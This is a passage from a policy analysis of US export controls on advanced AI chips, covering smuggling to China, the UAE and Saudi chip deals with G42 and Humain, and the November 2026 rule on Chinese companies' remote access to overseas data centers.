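The number of smuggled chips depends partly on which sales the rules forbid. For a year after the first American controls of October 2022, Nvidia legally sold China the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as the forbidden chips but had slower chip-to-chip connections. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. They had little reason to pay smugglers until Washington banned both chips in October 2023.

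Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 for China and sold about 1.5 million. When Washington stopped those sales in April 2025, smuggling surged, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China in about three months. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. Epoch AI could not tell whether the black market recovered as a result.

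It estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, an increase of about two-thirds, but that their compute tripled because dealers switched to Blackwells. Smuggled compute would therefore have grown even if a control had held the number of chips constant.

In January 2026 the United States opened a legal route for some chips to reach China and Macau. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption that the bureau would deny licenses with case-by-case review for chips exported from the United States that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The B200, which has about 2.5 times the H100's compute, is far over the TPP limit.

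The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could seek licenses to send China up to 500,000. Those would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, not far below the median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

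The rule does not help resellers in third countries. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to re-exports of these chips to China and to sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. It is therefore no easier than before for a Malaysian distributor with H200s in stock to sell them lawfully to Shenzhen.

Legal sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were slow to start. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its total because regulators had not settled them. However, Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in March that the company was starting production for Chinese customers. Once the chips arrive in quantity, the number smuggled could fall while China's compute grows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes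 that the sales help Chinese companies make up their shortage of training compute in the short term and do not appear to slow China's effort to replace American chips.

Legal sales also make diversion harder to recognize. Before 2026, an H200 in a Chinese laboratory was strong evidence of a breach. Now an investigator has to find out who bought it and under what license. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes an October 2026 purchase that stands out only because the buyer was on an American blacklist. If an unlisted private company had bought the same chips, the procurement record alone would not have shown whether the sale was legal.

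## The chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

BIS published the limits when it opened legal chip sales to China in January 2026, but in the Gulf, American officials have mostly negotiated with a few state-backed buyers and kept many of the terms confidential. The main Emirati buyer is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that owns the cloud computing business Core42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The main Saudi buyer is Humain, owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. These companies want to run the chips in their own countries for customers in many others, so the terms of sale have to govern who uses a data center for years after delivery.

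### Microsoft as guarantor

Huawei, a Chinese technology company blacklisted by Washington, used to supply G42 with servers and other data center equipment. American spy agencies warned that G42 could become a conduit for technology to China, according to the New York Times article *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*. In 2023 a congressional committee urged the Commerce Department to look into trade restrictions on G42, citing its Chinese partners and its employees who came from Chinese firms connected to the government. G42 has denied any ties to the Chinese government or military. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023).

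Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. According to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), G42 first removed Huawei equipment from its operations and moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. The Biden administration had spent months negotiating security protections before it agreed to chip sales. Microsoft managed the chips, and G42 could sell Microsoft services that ran on them.

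As the operator, Microsoft was better placed than any visiting inspector to notice misuse and stop it. But it also owned part of the business it was auditing, so it could lose money if it found a problem.

### Pre-approved data centers and country caps

Licensing each order separately is awkward for a data center that needs tens of thousands of chips on a schedule. In September 2024, BIS extended Validated End User, an older program for trusted buyers, to data centers. An operator could apply once, disclose its customers, ownership and security measures, and give American officials a standing right to inspect the site. If BIS approved the site, suppliers could ship chips there without a license for each order. BIS could withdraw the approval if the operator broke the terms.

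The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, added caps on quantity. It sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could get almost nothing. All other countries were in the middle tier, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia but also Switzerland and Poland. Each middle-tier country had an allowance of 790 million TPP for ordinary purchases through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allowance was

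790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100-equivalents.

A pre-approved company could receive more, up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could get a general approval if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Because these limits capped how many chips could go to a country, they would have held even if every check there failed. The drawback was that they treated a Polish university and an Emirati state company much alike.

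The Trump administration abandoned the rule, including its caps, on the eve of the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out that earlier Biden-era rules still required government approval for every sale to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Officials therefore went back to deciding case by case.

### The deals of 2025

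On 15 May 2025, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site that G42 would build and operate with American companies. The two governments promised to strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, which establish who is renting the computing power. They reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers.

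The number of chips under discussion fell as the talks went on. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE were discussing more than a million, according to Fortune (2025). The Next Web gives the partnership's ceiling as 500,000 a year. G42 had sought 100,000 a year. In October, Washington approved sales to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to matching investments in the United States, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

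G42 and Humain got their own approvals in November 2025. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a type of Nvidia Blackwell chip. That is enough for a data center of about 100 megawatts. If each chip is worth at least 2.5 H100s, as the earlier B200 is, one approval covered

35,000 × 2.5 = 87,500 H100-equivalents

or more, which is well above the old national allowance of 50,000. It was still a small part of what the buyers wanted. Humain had announced the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*.

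Just Security reports that the Commerce Department authorized the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. An approval granted partly in return for investment is weak evidence that officials thought the buyer was safe.

### Which conditions are public

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the November approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised that BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not list the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argued for more Gulf partnerships but found the wording vague and urged the department to publish the terms.

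Most of the public detail comes from G42. According to Inc. Arabia, the company says that its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, governs its American chips and that it secured approval for the system under BIS guidelines. Semafor describes data centers that G42 built only with Western hardware, with the computing equipment physically separate from cameras and cooling systems. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors and does not allow Chinese nationals to work there. It also monitors activity in real time, so a sudden rise in one customer's computing use might show that the customer was training a large model.

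In February 2026, G42 announced a further system. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, who told a House committee that the company would use cryptographic tracking and verify end users. Helberg said that G42 had agreed, in what he called a voluntary pilot, to build a shared picture of activity on its Emirati clusters so that American officials could confirm that nobody was misusing them.

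These accounts describe the equipment and procedures G42 says it has, but not its duties under the license. The public does not know how often G42 had to report to BIS, whether some customers needed prior approval, how much compute one customer could rent, or whether American officials could arrive unannounced. Commerce has also not published what would count as a breach. Publishing a reporting schedule would do little to help a thief, though there are good reasons to keep a data center's defenses secret. The department published the same single phrase about Humain's terms.

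### The July 2026 rule

BIS then stopped requiring those licenses for selected buyers. The rule took effect on 10 July 2026, and BIS published it four days later in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

American export regulations sort countries into lettered groups that determine which license exceptions exporters can use. BIS moved the UAE from Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) to Group A:5, which includes South Korea and many European allies. Exporters can now use more license exceptions for Emirati customers, and several end-use restrictions on goods for rockets and drones no longer apply there. BIS's reasons for the change included the UAE's export control system and its role in the American campaign against Iran. The BIS table of country groups marks the UAE only under A:5, and not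 in the columns for members of the four main multilateral export control regimes.

Membership in Group A:5 usually brings two benefits. Exporters can use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission to ship sensitive goods, including some military items, if they keep records and meet other conditions. BIS also does not enforce its license requirement for advanced AI chips in A:5 countries. For the UAE, BIS limited both benefits to buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8.

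| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud) and Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
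| Anyone else | No | No | Can apply to join the list |

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list for the relevant benefit, but purchasers and intermediaries do not have to be. An unlisted distributor can therefore handle the chips between the factory and Abu Dhabi. In other places, smugglers have repacked servers at this stage.

No entry limits quantity. G42 could buy 35,000 chips under its November license, but since July it has been able to buy as many as Nvidia will sell it.

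A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Pentagon, which ordinarily takes part in reviewing license applications. BIS says it will weigh each applicant's compliance record and American security interests. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund, is not on the list, but BIS said it intended to look favorably on license applications involving it.

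BIS estimated that the change would eliminate about 50 of the roughly 30,500 license applications it handles a year and save $950 in paperwork. But one application can cover tens of thousands of chips, and each gave officials a chance to attach conditions.

### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 to keep their status without a new application. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, gives the date as 10 April, but the Federal Register has 6 April in both the explanation of the rule and the regulation itself. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the approval as lasting 270 days from filing, and 270 days after 10 July is 6 April.

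The explanation and the regulation also differ on whether the authorization depends on ownership. Under the explanation, the companies must apply again if they fail to become American. The regulation does not mention ownership, and the authorization expires automatically on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS". A change of owner may therefore not be enough, and BIS would probably also have to extend the approval or add G42 to the list of American companies. BIS also did not explain what would make G42 American. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of it.

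G42 has been exploring ways to do this. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that it was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September, Bloomberg's sources described exploratory talks about a majority stake, with a new entity in the United States as another option. G42 declined to comment on the talks. Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala are already shareholders.

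The Next Web argues that American ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that would not need renewing. That seems too strong, because BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment and could remove a company from the list in the same way. American ownership would make it easier for US courts and regulators to reach the company, but its UAE data centers and their staff would still be in Abu Dhabi and under Emirati law.

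The deadline is also weaker than it looks, because BIS made no provision for recovering chips that G42 has already received. If G42 doubts it will keep its status, it has a reason to take delivery of as many chips as it can before April, as buyers in Southeast Asia did before the Diffusion Rule was due to start in May 2025. The main limits on these deliveries would be Nvidia's supply and G42's buildings and electricity.

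### What still binds the buyers

The November security conditions were part of a license, and G42's new purchases do not need one. Its earlier chips are probably free of those conditions too, since BIS's general licensing rules release foreign buyers from license conditions once the goods no longer need a license. Just Security concludes that limits on Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centers lapsed for this reason.

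Companies on the list are still subject to the end-use and end-user rules, including the Entity List and, since November 2026, the rule on remote access by Chinese companies. G42 also cannot pass its chips to an unlisted company in the UAE without a license, or send them on to China.

The other promises do not come from export regulations. They include the know-your-customer pledge of May 2025, the agreement behind Microsoft's investment and G42's voluntary tracking system. If the company broke one of these, Washington would have to rely on diplomacy, Microsoft or the threat of removing G42 from the list.

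The approval of the Emirati armed forces has received less attention than G42's. It lets them buy advanced chips indefinitely, and BIS attached no special limits on military use. The Emirati armed forces are also the declared buyer of mortar rounds found in Darfur, although the UAE denies arming either side in Sudan.

### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

Saudi Arabia, by contrast, remains in Group D:4, so exporters still need a license to send it advanced chips. Humain's November 2025 approval, whose conditions are unpublished, therefore matters more now than G42's does.

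Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services were reportedly using them. By the end of August 2026 it was also using AMD's MI355X chips to serve customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October Humain announced a plan with Nvidia for about 27,000 more chips and 84 megawatts of computing capacity, with 50 megawatts going to an unnamed American customer. Deployment was to begin in the last quarter of 2026, with larger installations from mid-2027.

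Those 27,000 chips are below the 35,000 limit, but the order may not fit under it. Commerce set the limit in GB300 equivalents, so a faster chip would presumably count as more than one, and Humain has already used part of its allowance. Hancock also reports plans for a 500-megawatt Saudi data center with Elon Musk's xAI. It would need some 175,000 chips at the ratio implied by the November approvals, about 350 chips per megawatt.

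Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE. If Washington agrees, it will stop reviewing individual sales to much of the region. If it refuses, it will have to explain why the chips are safer in the UAE than in Saudi Arabia. BIS has cited the UAE's export controls and its partnership with the United States, which only partly answer that question.

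### What arrived, and what the war changed

Only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size, had reached G42 before the July rule. G42 had expected to finish the first 200 megawatts of the campus in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025). On 8 December 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first two buildings, which have that capacity, were complete.

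Completed buildings may still lack servers. By the same ratio, 200 megawatts would take about 70,000 GB300s, twice what G42's November license allowed. The rest would have to come from American companies' chips or license-free purchases since July. The split of servers between G42 and its American partners is not public, although much of the argument about oversight depends on it.

The Iran war threatened the Abu Dhabi campus more directly than any export rule did. In March 2026, Iranian attacks hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named the campus as a target. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, missiles again struck Amazon data centers in Bahrain.

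The Emirates have reportedly responded by planning smaller sites across the country instead of a single campus. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report, based on six unnamed sources, of plans for underground halls, air defenses and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive military work. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. If the government carries it out, inspectors will have more places to visit, including military sites that are hard to access. Bombed data centers would also make chips harder to count, because an owner could report missing servers as destroyed.

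The war has also made Gulf data centers more expensive. An analysis in Just Security assumed a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. Under those assumptions, the returns on a data center in the UAE fell below those in the United States. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt site took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States.

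However, investors have not left. The Middle East Institute counts eight to ten gigawatts of planned AI capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and argues that the attacks did not change the region's basic advantages. OpenAI's position is less clear. In The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a spokesperson said the company was making good progress in the UAE. But OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, and the Abu Dhabi project has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase.

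### Did Washington give up too much?

Supporters of the sales argue that the Gulf will buy AI infrastructure from somebody, and that if American companies run its data centers, they can choose the customers and keep Chinese hardware out. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in 2025 that China was catching up fast and that the country that built its network of partners quickest would win. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington described the November licenses as a sign of confidence between the two governments.

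G42's break with Huawei supports this argument but also the critics' case. The company changed suppliers while Washington was deciding whether to let it have chips, which suggests that refusing or delaying sales can win concessions. By July 2026, Washington had given the UAE what it wanted, and Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments or visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank critical of the deals, had urged the administration to put security first and cited the UAE's links to sanctions evasion.

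The case for sites under American management also does not cover everything BIS approved. It supports listing Microsoft or Oracle, which operate under American law and have their own reasons to protect their technology. It is weaker for G42, which can now own the chips itself, possibly without an American company running them. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, written after a visit by American scholars in late 2024, called the UAE a critical test case for dealing with countries that want good relations with both Washington and Beijing. The safeguard there was originally Microsoft's control of the chips.

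The critics' most serious charge is that Washington gave up its main way of seeing what happens in Emirati data centers. BIS points to its export control officer in the UAE and its close work with Emirati authorities. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate", and the company maintains that the change will strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42's tracking system could be part of an answer. If it works as Helberg described, officials would learn more from it about who uses the chips than from a license condition and an occasional visit.

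So far, however, that rests on the company's promises and a sympathetic official's testimony. No outside test of the system is public, and G42 has no published duty under the July rule to keep it running. The approaching deadline gives the company a strong reason to cooperate until April 2027. What happens after that depends on whether BIS makes the monitoring a condition of any extension, which it could do without changing anything else. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that the administration's AI Action Plan calls for strong enforcement of export controls.

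Shortly before Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business of the Trump family. The family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, also has a stake in it. Just Security puts the price at half a billion dollars and suggests that the connection may have helped the UAE obtain the July rule. Democrats raised the purchase at the February hearing. Helberg rejected the implication, saying it assumed that the UAE had received technology it could not otherwise have had, when the United States wants to export AI chips. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China.

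No authority has found improper conduct, and the timing alone does not prove that the investment influenced a decision. The approvals came slowly, and Washington left G42 out in October 2025, which makes a simple exchange of investment for approvals less likely. The July rule also has other explanations, including the UAE's support in the war. But officials can have a conflict of interest even if it does not change their decisions. As long as the November license terms stay secret, outsiders cannot check whether the department held G42 to the same standard as a buyer with no such connection.

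## Renting computing power across borders

Until November 2026, American export law barely regulated who could rent a chip once an approved buyer owned it. A Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it could lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia from an operator with no Chinese parent. BIS closed part of that gap on 19 November.

### Why renting was not an export

Export rules apply when somebody ships an item, re-exports it or transfers it to a new user. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Johor, the server stays in Johor and the operator still owns it. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly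 did not treat a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the user could not download the program and received no code or license key.

The rule on Chinese ownership did not fill the gap, because it applied to the company that received the chips. When BIS (2026) confirmed that rule in May, it also told bona fide data center operators that they did not have to stop using their chips if they were otherwise complying.

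The customer can also be hard to identify. A Chinese group can sign the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, or rent from a reseller that leases capacity from the operator. The operator sees the account and its usage but usually cannot read the customer's code or data, and many customers would leave if it could. If 2,000 chips run at full power for six weeks, the operator can guess that somebody is training a model, but cannot tell whether it is a shopping assistant or a tool for finding flaws in other people's software.

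The US government had tried to address cross-border renting before. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further for some shipments to close allies, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside the allied group. If the shipment exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips left. BIS never enforced the rule. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which the House has passed, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026).

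### How much Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk has published the best available estimate of the compute that Chinese companies can reach abroad. Its median, from spring 2026, is about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The median is 37 percent of all the compute ChinaTalk attributes to China, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips, and more than the 904,000 it attributes to the entire Chinese chip industry.

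The analyst, Aqib Zakaria, started with the clusters that Chinese companies are known to use. The largest and least certain is in Johor, where the American company Oracle works with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Using tender documents and press reports, he added ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects across Southeast Asia, and for capacity in American, European and other Asian data centers. For a few sites, such as those of INF Tech, the chip count is confirmed. He then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered clusters, and ran a simulation that drew a value from each range.

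The multiplier is a guess, like the detection rate in the smuggling estimates. Cloud companies could supply the real figure, but when Zakaria asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, none would tell him. He thinks the smaller "neoclouds" are the least understood part of the market. He had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity, but he did not know how many providers had agreed. The estimate also counts chips that Chinese companies could access, some of which may be serving American customers.

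Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use this compute for large training runs, because signals take time to travel between China and the data center. That objection seems weak for a large cluster in one place, because training depends on fast connections among the chips and engineers can start a run remotely. Distance matters much more if the chips are spread over many sites. A commenter on the article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle, which is at least as plausible.

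Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible chip diversion, also rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, according to ABC News. Before November, the renting alone would not have broken the chip rules unless Megaspeed turned out to have a Chinese parent company.

### What the November rule requires

The new control restricts the supply of chips rather than treating the rental of computing power as an export. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that gives "significant" compute to certain customers. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The access may be direct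 or indirect, and the data center may be anywhere outside the United States. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of denial.

Compute is "significant" when the chips' combined TPP exceeds 12,000,000. Morrison Foerster explains that this total can cover one data center or several "linked" ones, whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. An operator with three buildings linked this way in Johor therefore cannot count each one separately.

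The rule also covers later changes of use. If an operator in Thailand buys 5,000 chips for Thai banks and two years later offers half of them to a Chinese developer, that counts as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a license even if it had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

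Operators already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests BIS would punish them mainly by withholding further chip shipments.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media company shows its users. It also requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries and repeals the unenforced control on model weights. The five-country requirement excludes American-headquartered companies, but this exclusion does not cover remote access. Oracle could receive chips in Johor under the exclusion and still need a license to rent more than the threshold amount of computing power to ByteDance.

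The November rule does not seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, since it applies to exports and to transfers abroad. A Chinese company that was refused a cluster in Malaysia could apparently ask to rent one in Virginia. An American provider might well refuse, but the rule would not require it to.

### About 760 chips

The threshold is easier to judge in hardware. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives its TPP:

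1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

This fits the January 2026 rule on sales to China, in which BIS (2026) put the H200, a chip with the same peak speed, below 21,000 TPP. The number of H100s at the threshold is then

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

Ninety-five eight-chip servers draw roughly a megawatt, and their chips would cost about $17 million at the price in the Texas smuggling case.

A Blackwell chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s and has a TPP of around 39,500. Nvidia sells Blackwells in racks of 72, and each rack has a TPP of about 2.84 million. Four racks total 11.4 million, just under the limit, and a fifth would exceed it.

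The threshold is low compared with what the largest models require. At a third of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform the 10^26 operations that the California statute uses to define a frontier model. A company that stays under the limit therefore cannot train a competitive frontier model on one such cluster, but it could still adapt an existing model or run many copies of one. The control covers more than training, since BIS describes its target as computing power that can train or run advanced models. Recommender systems are the only commercial use it exempts.

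### Where the rule can fail

End-use controls on rented computing power depend on what the seller or operator knows. American export rules define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company ignored the facts or avoided learning them. But a chipmaker supplying a new data center may not know how its chips will be used, because the data center has no customers yet. By the time customers arrive, the duty has passed to the operator. The operator has the best information, although it is usually a foreign company that makes its money by renting out computing power.

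BIS's strongest leverage over such an operator is the operator's need for more chips. A company that refreshes its servers every few years therefore has much more to lose than one set up to hold a single cluster.

An operator that checks its customer's ownership may find a Singaporean company that belongs to a Cayman Islands company whose registered shareholders are nominees. Even American officials have published no finding on who owns Megaspeed, so an operator's sales team probably could not trace such ownership in a week. BIS tells operators to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, which is a wider search than the license test requires. The license requirement depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so a Chinese developer might avoid it by moving its holding company to Singapore and keeping its engineers in Beijing. Officials could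 argue that the real headquarters had not moved, but only if someone noticed the arrangement.

A customer can also split its orders. If it rents 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it has 7,500 chips, but no operator reaches the threshold. The test for linked data centers does little to prevent this, since no operator knows about the other nine. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is sensible legal advice, but it also shows how an operator could stay under the threshold at each site while serving a good deal of Chinese demand.

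Chips split among ten buildings, however, cannot easily train one large model together, though they can run finished models or small experiments well. One determined developer could probably evade the rule this way for a while, but the industry as a whole could not, because Chinese companies would need about 1,350 separate parcels of 760 chips to keep all the compute in ChinaTalk's median estimate.

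Measuring use is a less obvious problem. BIS writes of significant "volumes" of compute, but TPP measures speed. A customer that uses 1,500 H100s for half of every day is under the threshold by average use (750) but at nearly twice the threshold by peak use. Cloud customers add and drop chips by the hour, so operators will need to know which measure counts. They will also need to know whose use to add together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to "an entity" and in others to "companies". If operators may count each customer separately, two unrelated Chinese firms could each rent 700 H100s in the same building without either reaching the threshold.

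The recommender exemption has the opposite weakness, because it depends on purpose, which the operator is least able to see. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems on the same kinds of chips that train language models. An operator could look for clues in the pattern of use, since the load from serving recommendations rises and falls with the number of people on the app, while a long training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night. But companies train recommender models too, so constant use doesn't prove that a customer is training a language model.

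Requiring providers to identify their customers and report the large ones would address several of these problems. ABC News reports that overseas data centers serving companies in the embargoed countries must now identify their end users, but that helps only if the operator realizes that a customer is one of those companies. ChinaTalk argues for a broader scheme that would let the government see what providers see, and concedes that it must limit both the intrusion into customers' privacy and the providers' legal liability. With reports from every provider, officials could spot a customer that had rented 750 chips in ten places, which even an honest operator could not do alone.

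### What the rule changes in the Emirates

The rule applies worldwide, which matters most in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security objected in August 2026 that limits on Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centers had lapsed, which was a fair reading of the law at the time. Since November, a listed buyer such as G42 has needed a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, even though it can import the chips without one.

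The criticism is out of date on the prohibition, but part of it still holds. A license lets BIS demand reports, approve customers in advance and set terms for smaller amounts of compute. The November rule gives BIS none of these powers over an operator below the threshold, and an operator above it has to come forward on its own. If G42 rented 700 H100s to a Chinese firm, the remote-access rule would not require it to tell anyone. BIS would have to rely on G42's voluntary tracking system, or on BIS officers, to find out.

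### Objections and expected effects

Morrison Foerster, a law firm that represents the industry, calls the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites key issues for public comment, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027. Because a one-megawatt cluster can reach the threshold, the rule will cover a lot of ordinary commercial hosting. The firm also describes as "contestable" several of BIS's assertions about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese customers before the rule.

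Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions against those assertions. BIS could answer that chips "for" a Chinese-headquartered company already needed a license. But if a Singaporean operator bought a cluster to fill one ByteDance contract, the chips could reasonably be considered to be for either company. That ambiguity was a good reason to write the new rule, but it makes punishing anyone under the old one hard to justify.

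BIS defends the control as a "logical extension" of the limits on physical sales, and it can cite the recommender exemption and case-by-case review as concessions to lawful business. Many members of Congress think American controls are still too loose. Lawler's bill would put remote access into the statute, making it harder for a later administration to return to the 2009 position.

The case-by-case review leaves a lot of room for political influence. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never known that to happen with a BIS rule. BIS must therefore interpret a threshold that others chose. The administration also released the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia,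 where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Trump had just suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The same concern could affect license decisions.

Chinese developers expect serious effects if Washington enforces the rule strictly. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a similar mood across the industry. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could fall up to nine months further behind.

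These forecasts deserve some caution. Moonshot's is for a complete cutoff, but the rule allows licenses and small clusters. American AI companies are also cracking down on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers, so a slowdown would have more than one possible cause. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, and its usual schedule would bring the next major model in about January 2027. Existing rental contracts can run until 17 February without a license, so a January release would be weak evidence of the rule's effect. The release after that would be a much better test.

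Developers that lose access to rented chips will look for others. Some can apply to buy H200s legally, and some will turn to Chinese chips, but ChinaTalk estimates that they rent more compute abroad than the Chinese chip industry had produced in total. The remaining source is the black market. If the November rule works as intended, it will probably raise the price Chinese buyers are willing to pay smugglers.

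## How a model spreads once it is exported

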